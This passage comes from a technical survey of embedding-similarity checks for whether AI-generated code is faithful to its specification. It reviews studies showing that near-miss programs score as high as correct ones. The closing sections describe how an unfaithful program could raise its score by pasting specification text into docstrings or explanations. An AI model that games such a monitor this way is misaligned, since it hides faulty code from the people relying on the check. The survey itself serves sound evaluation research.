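*P* is low if the new code contains tokens with no counterpart in the reference code, and *R* is low if it lacks tokens found in the reference code. The usual score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This keeps more detail than a single vector, but the averaging still hides small edits. Suppose the reference is the faithful hospital program, which is about 200 tokens long. If the dozen tokens missing from the faulty version had best matches with a similarity of only 0.7, and all the others matched perfectly, *R* would still be 0.982.

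Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, tested CodeBERTScore on programs that ten language models wrote for HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of short Python problems with tests. The score's correlation with passing all the tests was 0.162, so the score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether a program passes. Its correlation with editing effort, measured as the number of single-character changes needed to turn the generated code into the reference code, was 0.72. Editing effort itself had a correlation of 0.186 with passing the tests, slightly higher than CodeBERTScore's.

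Average scores differ little between models that pass many tests and models that pass few, which makes a pass mark hard to set. On HumanEval, one version of Code Llama passed the tests on 1.8% of the tasks and had an average CodeBERTScore of 0.705, while GPT-4 passed on 66.5% and averaged 0.857. On MBPP, GPT-3.5 solved more tasks than CodeQwen (79% against 62%) but had a lower average score. Replacing the variable names in the new code with generic ones, which doesn't change what the code does, lowered the average from 0.879 to 0.847.

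Ghoummaid and colleagues found a stronger relationship when they tested CodeBERTScore on HumanEval. Its correlation with passing was between 0.33 and 0.41, depending on the programming language. They used programs from a single model, while Naik pooled programs from ten, which may explain some of the difference. Even these correlations are too weak to justify accepting or rejecting individual programs by their scores.

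Researchers still use this design, particularly in scientific computing, where running the code properly can be difficult. In *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models*, Stürmer, Knack and colleagues (2026) had ten models write code that turns a description of a system of pipes, pumps and tanks into a working simulation. They also wrote correct versions by hand and computed the cosine between CodeBERT embeddings of the generated and handwritten code. Separately, they measured whether the generated code ran, whether it called the right functions with the right arguments, and whether the simulation reproduced the right pressures and flows. The cosine had a negligible correlation with all of these measures. Stürmer and colleagues suggest that it may reflect style more than function, and they left it out of their main comparison. The weak correlation may be partly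 due to CodeBERT, which also did badly on the circuits.

Natarajan (2026), in *AstraAI*, relies on the cosine much more heavily. AstraAI is a coding assistant for high-performance computing, and the evaluation compares its C++ code with verified code on six tasks. Natarajan first replaces local variable names in both programs with standard placeholders to remove one harmless source of difference. On a solver for Poisson's equation, AstraAI raised the scores of three of the four models to 1.00, from between 0.81 and 0.89. A score of 1.00 is good evidence that the code is correct, since it is probably almost identical to the verified code. Lower scores are harder to interpret. One model fell from 0.99 to 0.92 on another task, and the evaluation doesn't show whether its code got worse or just different. Natarajan acknowledges that correct programs can get different scores, and leaves compiling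 the code and checking its numerical results to future work.

A high similarity to reference code is therefore more informative than a low one. A score very close to 1 suggests that the new code is nearly a copy of a program known to be correct, although a near-copy can still contain an error. A lower score may mean only that the model solved the problem in another way, which most specifications allow.

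### Encoders trained on correctness

The remaining option is to compare the specification with the program directly, but with an encoder trained to separate correct code from incorrect code. MATCH, the metric that Ghoummaid and colleagues developed at Bosch, is the most thorough attempt at this for ordinary programming languages.

MATCH encodes the task description with BERT, a general language model, and the program with either CodeBERT or a version of CodeBERT adapted to one programming language. A further layer maps both outputs into a shared 768-dimensional space, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two resulting vectors. Ghoummaid and colleagues tried two kinds of layer. The linear layer transforms each vector separately. The cross-attention layer lets the description and the code influence each other's vectors, so in principle it can match the words "by patient" with the line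 of code that makes the split. With the cross-attention layer, however, the system can't compute a program's vector once and reuse it with another description.

For programs with a simple right or wrong label, the loss is

$$L=\begin{cases}1-f & \text{if the program is correct}\\ \max(0,\;f-m) & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

where *f* is the cosine and *m* is a margin that the developers choose. With a margin of 0.3, a wrong program that scores 0.5 adds 0.2 to the loss and one that scores 0.1 adds nothing. A correct program adds to the loss until it reaches 1. The standard contrastive loss depends only on the gaps between scores, but this one depends on the scores themselves, which gives a pass mark something to refer to. A second version of the loss handles labels on a scale, such as the share of tests passed. It trains the encoder to give a cosine of −1 to a program that passes none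 of its tests, 0 to one that passes half, and 1 to one that passes them all.

The main experiment used programs that OpenAI's Codex model wrote for HumanEval tasks in four languages, and the labels came from running the tests. The table gives the Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking by score with the ranking by correctness. ICE-Score uses a model as a judge, in this case GPT-4o.

| Metric | Java | Python | JavaScript | C++ |
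|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH, linear layer | 0.701 | 0.701 | 0.630 | 0.688 |
| MATCH, cross-attention layer | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.602 | 0.639 |
| ICE-Score | 0.504 | 0.310 | 0.437 | 0.485 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.403 | 0.418 | 0.389 | 0.390 |

The linear version kept its language-specific code encoder frozen, while the cross-attention version trained an ordinary CodeBERT, so those two rows differ in more than the layer. On MBPP-Eval, a larger set of Python programs labelled with the share of tests each passes, the linear version reached 0.516. CodeScore, another metric trained on test results, reached 0.488 with the same inputs.

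If half the programs were correct, a correlation of 0.70 would mean that a randomly chosen correct program outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one about 90% of the time. This is much better than any other result in this section for ordinary code, and it suggests that the choice of training labels matters a great deal.

However, the HumanEval figures may be too high. Ghoummaid and colleagues split the dataset at random into training, validation and test sets, five times over. They kept the test set out of training, but they don't report keeping all the programs for one task in the same set. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so if they split it by program, most test tasks would also have appeared in training, through other attempts at the same problem. The encoder could then learn which tasks Codex usually solves and give high scores to any program for those tasks, without learning much about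 the code. This would be the same mistake as in the hospital program, where visits by one patient can fall in both sets. Until someone repeats the experiment with a split by task, the figures of 0.63 to 0.70 are best read as upper estimates for new specifications. The lower figure on MBPP-Eval, where they used the splits supplied with the dataset, doesn't show whether the HumanEval figures are inflated, because the programs and labels are different too.

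Ghoummaid and colleagues describe a Python program meant to find all the words in a text with exactly *n* consonants. It mishandles capital vowels and fails its tests, but scores 0.774. A correct Java program in another example scores 0.714. The two scores come from encoders for different languages, but they show that a failing program can score close to a passing one. The developers regard the failing program's high score as a strength, because MATCH is meant for programmers who can fix a small bug themselves. They warn that MATCH may not be enough for production code and recommend adding unit tests or compilation checks. They also report that MATCH works better after training on data from the task being evaluated, and that its performance on entirely new kinds of task is uncertain.

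*Learning Representations Through Contrastive Neural Model Checking* shows what training can achieve when the specification is exact. The training data is about 296,000 pairs of a logic formula and a circuit that a synthesis tool built to satisfy it. Training treats every other pairing in a batch as a violation, which is wrong about 4% of the time. The trained model ranked the right circuit 17th out of 100 on average, compared with 41st for CodeBERT without this training, and ranked it first in 27% of searches. Among 1,000 circuits, the right one made the top ten in 40% of searches. In the other 60%, at least ten circuits that violated the specification scored higher than the one that satisfied it. That would be a poor result for a checkpoint, even though the scores of satisfying and violating pairs overlap only slightly. The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled pairs to answer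 yes or no, and it reached an F1 of 0.894.

Training of this kind depends on correct examples that are easy to produce. A synthesis tool can produce a circuit guaranteed to satisfy a formula, but no tool can do the same for an English specification.

Unlike these two studies, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Consistency of LLM Code Embeddings*, deliberately trained their encoder on near-misses, although they compared code with code and not with a specification. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write four kinds of variant of working programs: similar code that does the same thing, different code that does the same thing, different code that does something else, and similar code that does something else. They used tests to confirm which variants behaved like the original. An encoder should score the first two kinds high and the others low.

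An off-the-shelf encoder, bge-en-icl, did very badly on pairs of programs that look alike but behave differently. It scored 0.029 on variants of student programs and 0.392 on variants of HumanEval solutions. Training on such variants raised these scores to 0.560 and 0.975. Li and colleagues call these F1 scores, but since every pair in a category has the same right answer, they can be read as roughly the share of pairs that the encoder classified correctly. On HumanEval, the result for different-looking code that does the same thing stayed at about 0.92, so the improvement didn't come from giving every pair a lower score.

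The kind of training data made a large difference. In a separate test with another encoder, BGE-M3, the result on the look-alikes was 0.003 without further training. Training on an ordinary collection of student programs, where wrong matches are just solutions to other problems, raised it to 0.149, while training on the collection with look-alikes raised it to 0.743.

The same two language models wrote the training and test variants from the same instructions, so the encoder may have learned patterns specific to those models along with real differences in behaviour. Ordinary code search also improved by only about one percentage point. Even so, these results are the best evidence that an encoder can learn to detect small edits that change what code does. To apply the method to specifications, a team would need many approved texts, each with a faithful program and several near-misses such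 as the split by visit. The team could use tests to label programs that give wrong outputs, but someone would usually have to read the code to label a program that uses a wrong method and still produces plausible results.

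## Unfaithful code that scores as high as faithful code

A language model that writes code from an approved specification seldom writes a program for the wrong task. If the hospital group asks for a classifier, it is more likely to get one with a wrong comparison, a missing step or the wrong kind of split than to get a date parser. A similarity check can catch these mistakes only if the faulty programs score lower than faithful ones. With off-the-shelf encoders they often don't, and when they do, the difference is usually tiny.

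### One wrong edit

The most direct evidence comes from ExecRetrieval, the benchmark by Kapoor and Khan. It has 939 tasks in ten areas, including geometry, dates and sorting. Each task has a short English description, a correct Python function, a set of tests and up to four wrong versions of the function. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all the code and made one targeted change for each wrong version. When Kapoor and Khan ran the tests, every correct function passed all of its tests, and each of the 3,755 wrong versions failed at least one.

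They ran the wrong versions because, when they had asked earlier models for incorrect code, 127 of 400 attempts were correct. They therefore restricted GPT-5.4 to six mechanical kinds of edit, and the median edit changes a single character. For example, one function returns the smallest power of two that is at least *n*. A wrong version has `n <= 2` where the correct one has `n < 2`, so it returns 1 for an input of 2.

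Kapoor and Khan used 23 encoder configurations to rank all 4,694 functions by similarity to each description. They repeated the ranking with some or all of a task's own wrong versions removed. The table shows how often the correct function came first.

| Wrong versions of the correct function left in | Gemini Embedding 2 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 97.6% |
| One | 67.8% | 61.3% |
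| Two | 50.7% | 40.9% |
| Three | 40.2% | 29.0% |
| All (usually four) | 33.1% | 21.4% |

With all the wrong versions present, at least one scored higher than the correct function in 66.8% of tasks on Gemini Embedding 2 and 78.4% on Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The highest-scoring wrong version scored above the correct function by a median of about 0.002. When Gemini Embedding 2 ranked a failing function first, it was a wrong version of the right function 99.4% of the time. The score therefore reflects a function's topic almost perfectly but its behaviour only slightly.

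The 66.8% and 78.4% are high partly because the correct function has to outscore up to four edited versions. If four edits were each equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, the correct function would come first in only (1/2)⁴ ≈ 6% of tasks. For 16 of the 23 configurations, it came first in between 5% and 11% of tasks.

A specification check usually looks at one program, so the results for single pairs are more relevant. Across all the encoders, a wrong version scored at least as high as the correct one in 44.3% of comparisons. An encoder that captured nothing about behaviour would give about 50%. Even Gemini Embedding 2, one of the best encoders, failed to rank the correct function above a single near-miss about a third of the time. A larger encoder didn't clearly help either, since the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no statistically detectable improvement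 over the 4-billion one.

The type of error made little difference. Code with a wrong comparison scored at least as high as the correct code in 48.0% of cases, and code with an edge-case check removed did so in 39.3%. The rates for wrong operators, swapped arguments and two kinds of off-by-one error were between 42.8% and 47.0%.

Larger errors weren't easier to detect. The rate of undetected errors was 43.4% for edits of one character and 47.5% for edits of 6 to 20 characters. It fell to 39.5% for longer edits, but many of those remove an edge-case check, the type of error missed least often. Kapoor and Khan also tested functions with several errors, using four of the encoders and 371 tasks. Functions with one error scored at least as high as the correct one in 49.0% of comparisons, and functions with four errors in 47.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Plausibly, each edit moves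 the function's vector slightly in a direction that has little to do with the description, so adding more errors doesn't reliably move the vector away from the description.

These results come from short, self-contained functions with planted errors, and mistakes in real projects are more varied. Some of the "wrong" versions may not contradict their descriptions. The power-of-two task is described for positive integers, but its tests include 0, and the version without the initial check seems to fail only on that input. Kapoor and Khan acknowledge that tests can cover more than the description does. Such cases probably don't explain much of the result, because removed checks make up only 9% of the wrong versions.

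ExecRetrieval also measures ranking, so it doesn't show how many wrong programs would reach a given pass mark. But to accept a correct function and reject its near-miss, the pass mark would have to fall between two scores that often differ by only a few thousandths. The same pass mark would also have to work for other specifications, and the scores of the two correct programs on Jina AI's model card differ by more than 0.1.

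### Edited code compared with the original

Comparing new code with reference code avoids the difference between English and Python, but it doesn't solve this problem. In *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) edited correct solutions to programming problems. Some edits preserved the code's behaviour, such as renaming variables or adding code with no effect. Others changed it by swapping operators or altering the control flow. Nikiema and colleagues confirmed the effects with tests, and also paired solutions to different problems as a baseline. Each of the three kinds has 561 pairs. The table gives average similarities for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT (a variant that also uses the flow of data through a program) and an OpenAI encoder.

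| Pair | CodeBERT, cosine | CodeBERT, Euclidean | GraphCodeBERT, cosine | GraphCodeBERT, Euclidean | OpenAI, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited, same behaviour | 0.998 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.531 | 0.82 |
| Edited, different behaviour | 0.999 | 0.758 | 0.982 | 0.615 | 0.87 |
| Different problems | 0.966 | 0.331 | 0.765 | 0.212 | 0.22 |

All three encoders gave the harmful edits a higher average score than the harmless ones, probably because renaming variables changes many tokens while swapping an operator changes one.

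Nikiema and colleagues attribute much of this to cosine similarity and recommend Euclidean distance, converted to a similarity, instead. They report that it improves CodeBERT's results by 24% to 66%. Those percentages are the drops in score for pairs that should score low, from 0.999 to 0.758 (24%) and from 0.966 to 0.331 (66%). But the scores for pairs that should score high also dropped, from 0.998 to 0.688 (31%). The averages keep the same order under both measures, with the harmful edits still highest.

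If the vectors were normalised, the order had to stay the same, because cosine and Euclidean distance then rank all pairs identically. It is unclear from the paper whether they were. The dot products equal the cosines, which suggests normalised vectors, but Nikiema and colleagues attribute the improvement to vector length, which normalising removes. They do describe their text embeddings as normalised, and for those embeddings the Euclidean scores for pairs with different meanings were the same as the cosine scores or up to 0.03 higher.

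Security patches provide a test with real errors. Farhad and Dass (2026), in *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code*, compared 3,789 vulnerable C and C++ functions with their patched versions. The average cosine similarity was 0.9988 with CodeBERT and between 0.977 and 0.997 with four other code encoders. They call the CodeBERT scores "highly stable" and cite this as a reason to use cosine. They argue that high similarity isn't a weakness of the encoders, because most patches are small fixes that leave the rest of the function unchanged. They concede that similarity alone misses subtle changes that matter for security.

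Stability is a fair description if the aim is to measure how much of a function the patch rewrote. But a specification for the patch would say that the function must no longer allow the attack. A function that still allows it gets nearly the same vector as one that doesn't, so comparing the vectors would barely show whether the function meets that requirement.

CodeBERT also gives a high score to almost any pair of programs. In the experiment by Nikiema and colleagues, solutions to different problems averaged 0.966. A security patch lowers the score by less than 4% of the gap between identical code, which scores 1, and those unrelated solutions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different collections of code, but it shows why a consistently high score from this encoder is weak evidence that code follows its specification.

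Researchers in automated program repair met a similar problem earlier. In *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested the idea that a correct patch should leave code very similar to the buggy original. They expected the difference between whole files to be too small to measure, so they embedded only the changed lines and some context. Even so, the median cosine similarity between buggy and correctly patched code was 0.9973 with BERT.

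Tian and colleagues then set a cut-off that three quarters of a set of known correct patches met, and applied it to patches from 11 repair tools. In the main group, it removed 78.9% of the incorrect patches but kept only 57 of 893 correct ones. The 78.9% is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the incorrect patches changed the wrong file or the wrong place in the file, errors that are easy to detect without an encoder.

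A simple classifier trained on the BERT vectors did better. On a separate set of 1,000 patches, it scored a correct patch higher than an incorrect one about 81% of the time. The vectors therefore contained some information about correctness, but the cosine captured it poorly because it gives every coordinate the same weight.

### Missing and added requirements

Code can also be unfaithful because it leaves something out. A simplified model shows roughly how much this should lower the score. Suppose a specification has *n* requirements, and its embedding *s* is the sum of *n* mutually orthogonal unit vectors, one for each requirement. A faithful program has the same embedding, and a program that omits one requirement has an embedding *c* that is the sum of the other *n* − 1 vectors.

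The dot product of two different requirement vectors is 0, and the dot product of each with itself is 1. So *s* · *c* is the number of requirements the two texts share, which is *n* − 1. By the same reasoning, *s* has length √*n* and *c* has length √(*n* − 1). The score is

$$\cos(s,c)=\frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{n-1}}=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

A program that omits *k* of *n* requirements scores √((*n* − *k*)/*n*), so omitting one of 20 gives √(19/20) ≈ 0.975. A program could omit three of the 20 and still pass with a threshold of 0.9, or omit seven and pass with a threshold of 0.8. An unrequested addition lowers the score about as much as an omission. A program that meets all 20 requirements and does one unrelated extra thing scores √(20/21) ≈ 0.976.

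The result depends on four assumptions, none of which holds exactly.

The first assumption is that faithful code scores 1. Real code scores lower, partly because it looks different from English. If that difference adds one more component to the code's embedding, at right angles to all the requirements, a faithful program might score 0.767, like the Python example on Jina AI's model card. Omitting one of 20 requirements would then lower the score to 0.740. So 0.975 is better read as a small proportional loss than as a score to expect.

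The second assumption is that the embedding is a sum of separate parts. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (Lee, Goel and Ramchandran, 2024) tested this on English documents by reconstructing each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. Across eight encoders and five collections, the best weights accounted for 87.6% of the variation on average. The assumption is a reasonable approximation for prose, but nobody has shown that it holds as well for code.

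The third is that the requirements are at right angles, which is the least realistic assumption because requirements in one specification usually concern the same subject. If every pair of requirement vectors has a cosine of ρ, the formula becomes

$$\cos(s,c)=\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{1+(n-2)\rho}}$$

With ρ = 0.3 and 20 requirements, one omission lowers the score by 0.003, to 0.997, instead of by 0.025. The experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that the smaller drop is more realistic. When they removed half the sentences from the middle of documents, the median similarity to the original was still 0.95. For a text that loses half of its 20 sentences, the model predicts 0.71 if the sentences are unrelated and 0.95 if each pair has a cosine of 0.3.

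The last assumption is that all requirements have equal weight. Lee and colleagues found that the beginning of a text generally affects its embedding more than the rest. Removing the first half of a document's sentences left a median similarity 10.6% lower than removing the last half. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same pattern for one of OpenAI's encoders. On one collection, the embedding of a text's beginning had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with that of the whole text, compared with 0.73 for the end. If code behaves like prose in this respect, the effect of omitting a requirement on the score would depend on the requirement's position. The beginning of a Python file is often a list of imports, which provides little evidence of whether the program is faithful.

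Lee and colleagues also added meaningless filler text to the end of documents, equal to 20% of each document's length. The average similarity stayed between 0.96 and 1.00, depending on the type of encoder. An unrequested step near the end of a program could have a similarly small effect.

### Reversed and altered requirements

Instead of omitting a requirement, a program may do something that conflicts with it. In the model with right angles, let *r* be the cosine between the vector for the correct requirement and the vector for the one that replaces it. If the replacement is at right angles to the other requirements, the dot product is *n* − 1 + *r* and both embeddings have length √*n*, so

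$$\cos(s,c)=\frac{n-1+r}{n}=1-\frac{1-r}{n}$$

The loss is small when *r* is close to 1, and text encoders often give opposite statements similar embeddings. In Frias's audit, changing "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" in an instruction about chest tightness gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608 between the two versions. If this instruction were one of 20 requirements, reversing it would lower the overall score by only 0.002, compared with 0.025 for leaving it out.

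Other encoders have the same difficulty with negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" as a pair with a high cosine, and trains encoders on contrasting sentences to reduce the problem. Long sentences make the effect worse. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) that starts with a sentence of more than 40 words about grant funding, changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96, while a pair in which one sentence was negated scored 0.98.

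The drift guard that Frias audited had a threshold of 0.60 and missed all 56 instructions with changed meanings, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. The 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no threshold could have separated the two groups cleanly. Some changes were harder to detect than negation. In two sets of instructions, a faithful rewrite scored higher than one with a changed quantity or unit in only 16% and 7% of comparisons. For changes from "must" to "should", the figures were 0% and 12.5%.

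These results partly reflect how people write reversals and paraphrases. A reversal may need only one new word, while a faithful paraphrase replaces many, so a score that depends on wording will favour the reversal. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best encoders scored the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The test had only ten pairs of each kind, but it suggests that good encoders capture reversals and that differences in wording usually hide them. A team that compares a specification with a model's description of the code can't rely on the wording being matched this way.

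Encoders distinguish numbers even less reliably. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an investor with a 20% stake is a correct answer and one with a 5% stake is not. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity with the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7% on the basic set. The best result was 74.2%, from another encoder on single-digit decimals such as 0.8.

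This test is in one way harder than checking code against a specification, because the encoder has to capture that 20 is more than 15, whereas a specification and a faithful program will often contain the same number. But Deng and colleagues also ran a simpler test, changing only the size of a shareholding in a sentence from one whole number to the next. The cosines from Qwen3-Embedding-8B were close to 1, and higher than for the numbers alone. The rest of the sentence dominated the embedding, as the rest of a program probably would.

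### What this means for the hospital program

The hospital program could go wrong in many small ways besides the split. If it used `> 18` instead of `>= 18`, it would exclude everyone aged exactly 18, whom the specification keeps. With `test_size=0.3`, it would test on 30% of the data, and with `average="micro"`, it would report a different measure under the same label. Each edit changes only a few characters, much like the edits in ExecRetrieval. The score would probably change by only a few thousandths, and it could go up.

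A missing age limit would be easier to detect. The specification has about five requirements: the age limit, the split by patient, the proportions, the seeds and the measure. In the simplified model, omitting one of the five gives a score of 0.894, or 0.962 if each pair of requirements has a cosine similarity of 0.3. The age limit also comes first in the specification, and encoders tend to give more weight to text near the start. The same omission would be much harder to detect in a specification with 50 requirements.

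The faulty split is a borderline case. The faithful version has the argument `groups=df["patient_id"]`, which shares the word "patient" with the specification. The faulty program doesn't contain that word, so the faithful one may well score higher, and is more likely to than if the programs differed only in `<` and `<=`. But the rest of the code is the same, so the difference in scores is likely to be small. The group would also see only one of the two scores, so if the faulty program scored 0.740, the group wouldn't know that a faithful one would have scored 0.745.

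## Faithful code whose score falls, and text that raises a score

The scores of a faithful program and a near-miss often differ by only a few thousandths. A team could use that gap if nothing else affected the score, but rewriting a program without changing what it does can move its embedding a long way, and so can changing its names and comments.

### Rewrites that leave the behaviour unchanged

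Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Latent Space*, measured this for 14 encoders, four built for code and ten for general text. They took 100 short functions in each of C++, Java and Python and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in five ways. Some rewrites changed the program's data declarations, control flow (a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop) or division into functions. Others changed formatting, names and comments, or added dead code, such as a branch that never runs. They kept a rewrite only if it passed all 100 of its tests and a second model confirmed that the behaviour was unchanged, and they inspected a fifth of the rewrites by hand. This gave them 4,500 pairs of programs.

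For an original program *x* and its rewrite *x*′, with embeddings *f*(*x*) and *f*(*x*′), they define

$$\text{shift}(x,x')=100\times\bigl(1-\cos(f(x),f(x'))\bigr)$$

so a cosine of 0.9 is a shift of 10. The table gives the average shifts for seven of the encoders after heavy rewrites, which changed more than about two thirds of a program's blocks.

| Encoder | Data declarations | Control flow | Function boundaries | Dead code | Formatting and names |
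|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-Code-3 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| E5-Base | 5.6 | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 6.1 |
| Jina-Code-1.5B | 10.1 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 9.3 |
| CodeR | 10.2 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 12.2 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 11.4 | 7.6 | 17.7 | 17.9 | 13.8 |
| UniXcoder | 24.3 | 16.7 | 37.1 | 45.3 | 28.8 |

Heavy control-flow rewrites caused the smallest shift in each of the 14 encoders, and heavy dead code caused the largest in 13 of them. UniXcoder's 45.3 means that pairs of programs that pass the same tests have an average cosine similarity of only 0.55.

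That figure comes from an extreme edit. A rewrite that only inserts code must roughly triple the program's length to count as heavy. Light rewrites, which change up to a third of the blocks, are closer to what a team would see. Inserting dead code at the light level shifted UniXcoder by 9.5 and Qwen3-8B by 2.4. At this level, changes to formatting and names caused the largest shift in 8 of the 14 encoders. Few generated programs are mostly dead code, but any two programs for the same specification are likely to differ in their names and comments.

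The shifts are also hard to compare across encoders. E5-Base gives most pairs of texts a high score, so a shift of 9.6 probably covers a larger share of its score range than a shift of 8.9 does for Voyage-Code-3.

*CreativeBench* (2026) measures the effect of smaller edits with the CodeXEmbed encoder. Renaming one variable moved the embedding by a cosine distance (one minus the cosine) of 0.0008, reformatting by 0.0045, and adding a short comment by 0.0075. Adding comments that lengthened a program from 184 to 801 characters moved it by 0.0333. The paper treats all of these distances as small because different models' solutions to the same task are 0.0813 apart on average. But the longer comments produced about 40% of that distance without changing any code.

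### From a shift to a score against the specification

Sun and colleagues compared code with code, so a shift of 10 doesn't mean that the score against a specification falls by 0.10. The rewrite may move the program's embedding away from the specification's, towards it, or in some unrelated direction. If θ is the angle between the original program's embedding *c* and the rewritten program's embedding *c*′, and all vectors have length 1, then

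$$\cos(s,c')=\cos\theta\,\cos(s,c)+\sin\theta\,(s\cdot u)$$

where *u* is a unit vector at right angles to *c*, in the direction of the move.

Jina AI's newer code encoder gives a correct "Hello World!" program a score of 0.767 against its request. Heavy changes to formatting and names shift this encoder's embeddings by 9.3 on average, so cos θ is 0.907. If the shift is unrelated to the specification, *s* · *u* is 0 and the score falls to 0.907 × 0.767 ≈ 0.70. The score could be as low as 0.43 if the embedding moves directly away from the specification's, or as high as 0.97 if it moves directly towards it.

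This is a calculation, not a measurement, and it applies an average from other programs to a very short one. Still, if names and layout lowered a faithful program's score by 0.07, that drop would be more than ten times the drop for many near-misses.

### Grouping programs by function or by author

Sun and colleagues also tested what the encoders treat as similar. They used each program as a search query and counted how often the top ten results included at least one right answer. In the first test, a right answer was a solution to the same programming problem in another language, which random guessing would find about 0.3% of the time. In the second, it was a program by the same author for a different problem, which random guessing would find about 18% of the time.

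OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large found code for the same problem in 50.0% of queries and code by the same author in 94.8%. For Voyage-Code-3, the figures were 98.5% and 47.1%, respectively. Across the 14 encoders, the correlation between the two results was −0.932, so encoders that were better at one task tended to be worse at the other.

An encoder like Voyage-Code-3 is the better starting point for a specification check, because a specification describes what the code must do and usually not the programmer's habits. Being built for code doesn't make an encoder suitable. UniXcoder was built for code but found the same problem for only 0.126 of queries. Small shifts aren't enough either. Sun and colleagues report that encoders that are good at grouping by function shift less, but this holds only on average. E5-Base shifts little and found the same problem for 0.147 of queries, while CodeR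 shifts a lot and found it for 0.996.

The correlation of −0.932 mostly reflects two clusters of encoders. Among the five encoders best at finding programs that solve the same problem, scores for finding programs by the same author range from 0.32 to 0.48 with no obvious pattern. When Sun and colleagues instead trained small classifiers on the embeddings to predict a program's author or type of algorithm, the correlation was only −0.473, which could be chance with 14 encoders. So the study doesn't prove that an encoder must lose one kind of information to keep the other, though none of the 14 ranked near the top on both searches.

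The search test counts two programs as a match if they solve the same problem, whatever method they use, so a good result is less informative when the specification prescribes a method. An encoder that isn't sensitive to differences in implementation may also fail to distinguish splitting by visit from splitting by patient, which is the difference the hospital group cares about.

### Explanations that change while the code stays the same

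Teams that score a model's account of its code, instead of the code, have a related problem. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, altered 50 LeetCode programming problems in up to ten steps and had six language models solve each version. One series of alterations replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. In a problem about counting runs of non-space "characters", that word became "phonemes" and then "morphemes", but the models still wrote programs that split the text at spaces.

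They embedded the explanation that came with each program and measured its cosine distance from the explanation for the unaltered problem. More than half of the explanations at a distance of 0.30 or more still came with code that passed the original tests.

Passing those tests means the model had kept a solution that worked for the old problem, not that the code was faithful to the changed prompt. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some altered problems may still have been compatible with the old tests, and 50 problems is a small sample. They found that an explanation can change a lot while the program's tested behaviour stays the same.

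The example also suggests how an explanation could raise a score. One model's explanation repeated the word "morphemes", which would probably increase its similarity to the altered specification, even though the program did nothing with morphemes. This is an inference, because that similarity was not measured.

### Names, comments and docstrings

The wording of a program's variable and function names, comments, and docstrings (short descriptions of what functions do) has no effect when the program runs. In *SACL*, Gupta, Lakshmy and Xie (2025) removed these words in stages and ranked programs by their cosine similarity to a task description. They replaced names with placeholders such as `func_0` and `var_0`, so the programs still did the same thing.

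The table shows the average rank of the right program on HumanEval, where 1 is best. Either every program in the collection was stripped or only the right one was.

| What they removed | GIST-large, all stripped | GIST-large, right one stripped | OpenAI small, all stripped | OpenAI small, right one stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Comments and docstrings | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
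| These and variable names | 1.35 | 5.18 | 2.23 | 22.48 |
| These and function names | 8.05 | 20.29 | 1.74 | 1.95 |
| All of these | 87.18 | 288.27 | 25.92 | 96.98 |

With GIST-large, a correct program with its descriptive words removed ranked below nearly 300 programs for other tasks that still had such words. In one example where these words had been removed from all the programs, a correct function that returns a string of numbers scored 0.486 against its description, while an unrelated function that checks whether a sequence is linear scored 0.540 against the same description.

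The HumanEval figures exaggerate the effect because its task descriptions include the name of the function to be written, which makes the right program easier to find while the code still contains that name. MBPP has fewer such matches, but the fall was also steep there. GIST-large ranked the right program first for 98.6% of tasks with all the text in place, 62.4% without comments and docstrings, and 9.0% without comments, docstrings or names.

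Encoders do more than match words, though. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that adding likely identifiers to a search query helped a word-matching method far more than it helped encoders. This suggests that encoders already partly account for differences in vocabulary between a description and the code.

Training probably explains part of the reliance on words. Gupta and colleagues point out that the two halves of a training pair, such as a docstring and its function, tend to share vocabulary. Developers also often leave comments in the code they train models on. *AugmentedCode* (2021) describes keeping comments as the default for two early code-search systems and recommends putting them on both sides of the pair.

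An unfaithful program can therefore gain score by repeating the specification. Suppose the model had pasted the hospital group's four sentences into the faulty program as a docstring. At about 40 tokens to the program's 200, the copy would make up a sixth of the new file. If the file's embedding is a weighted average of the program's and the specification's, and the program alone scores 0.740, the new score is

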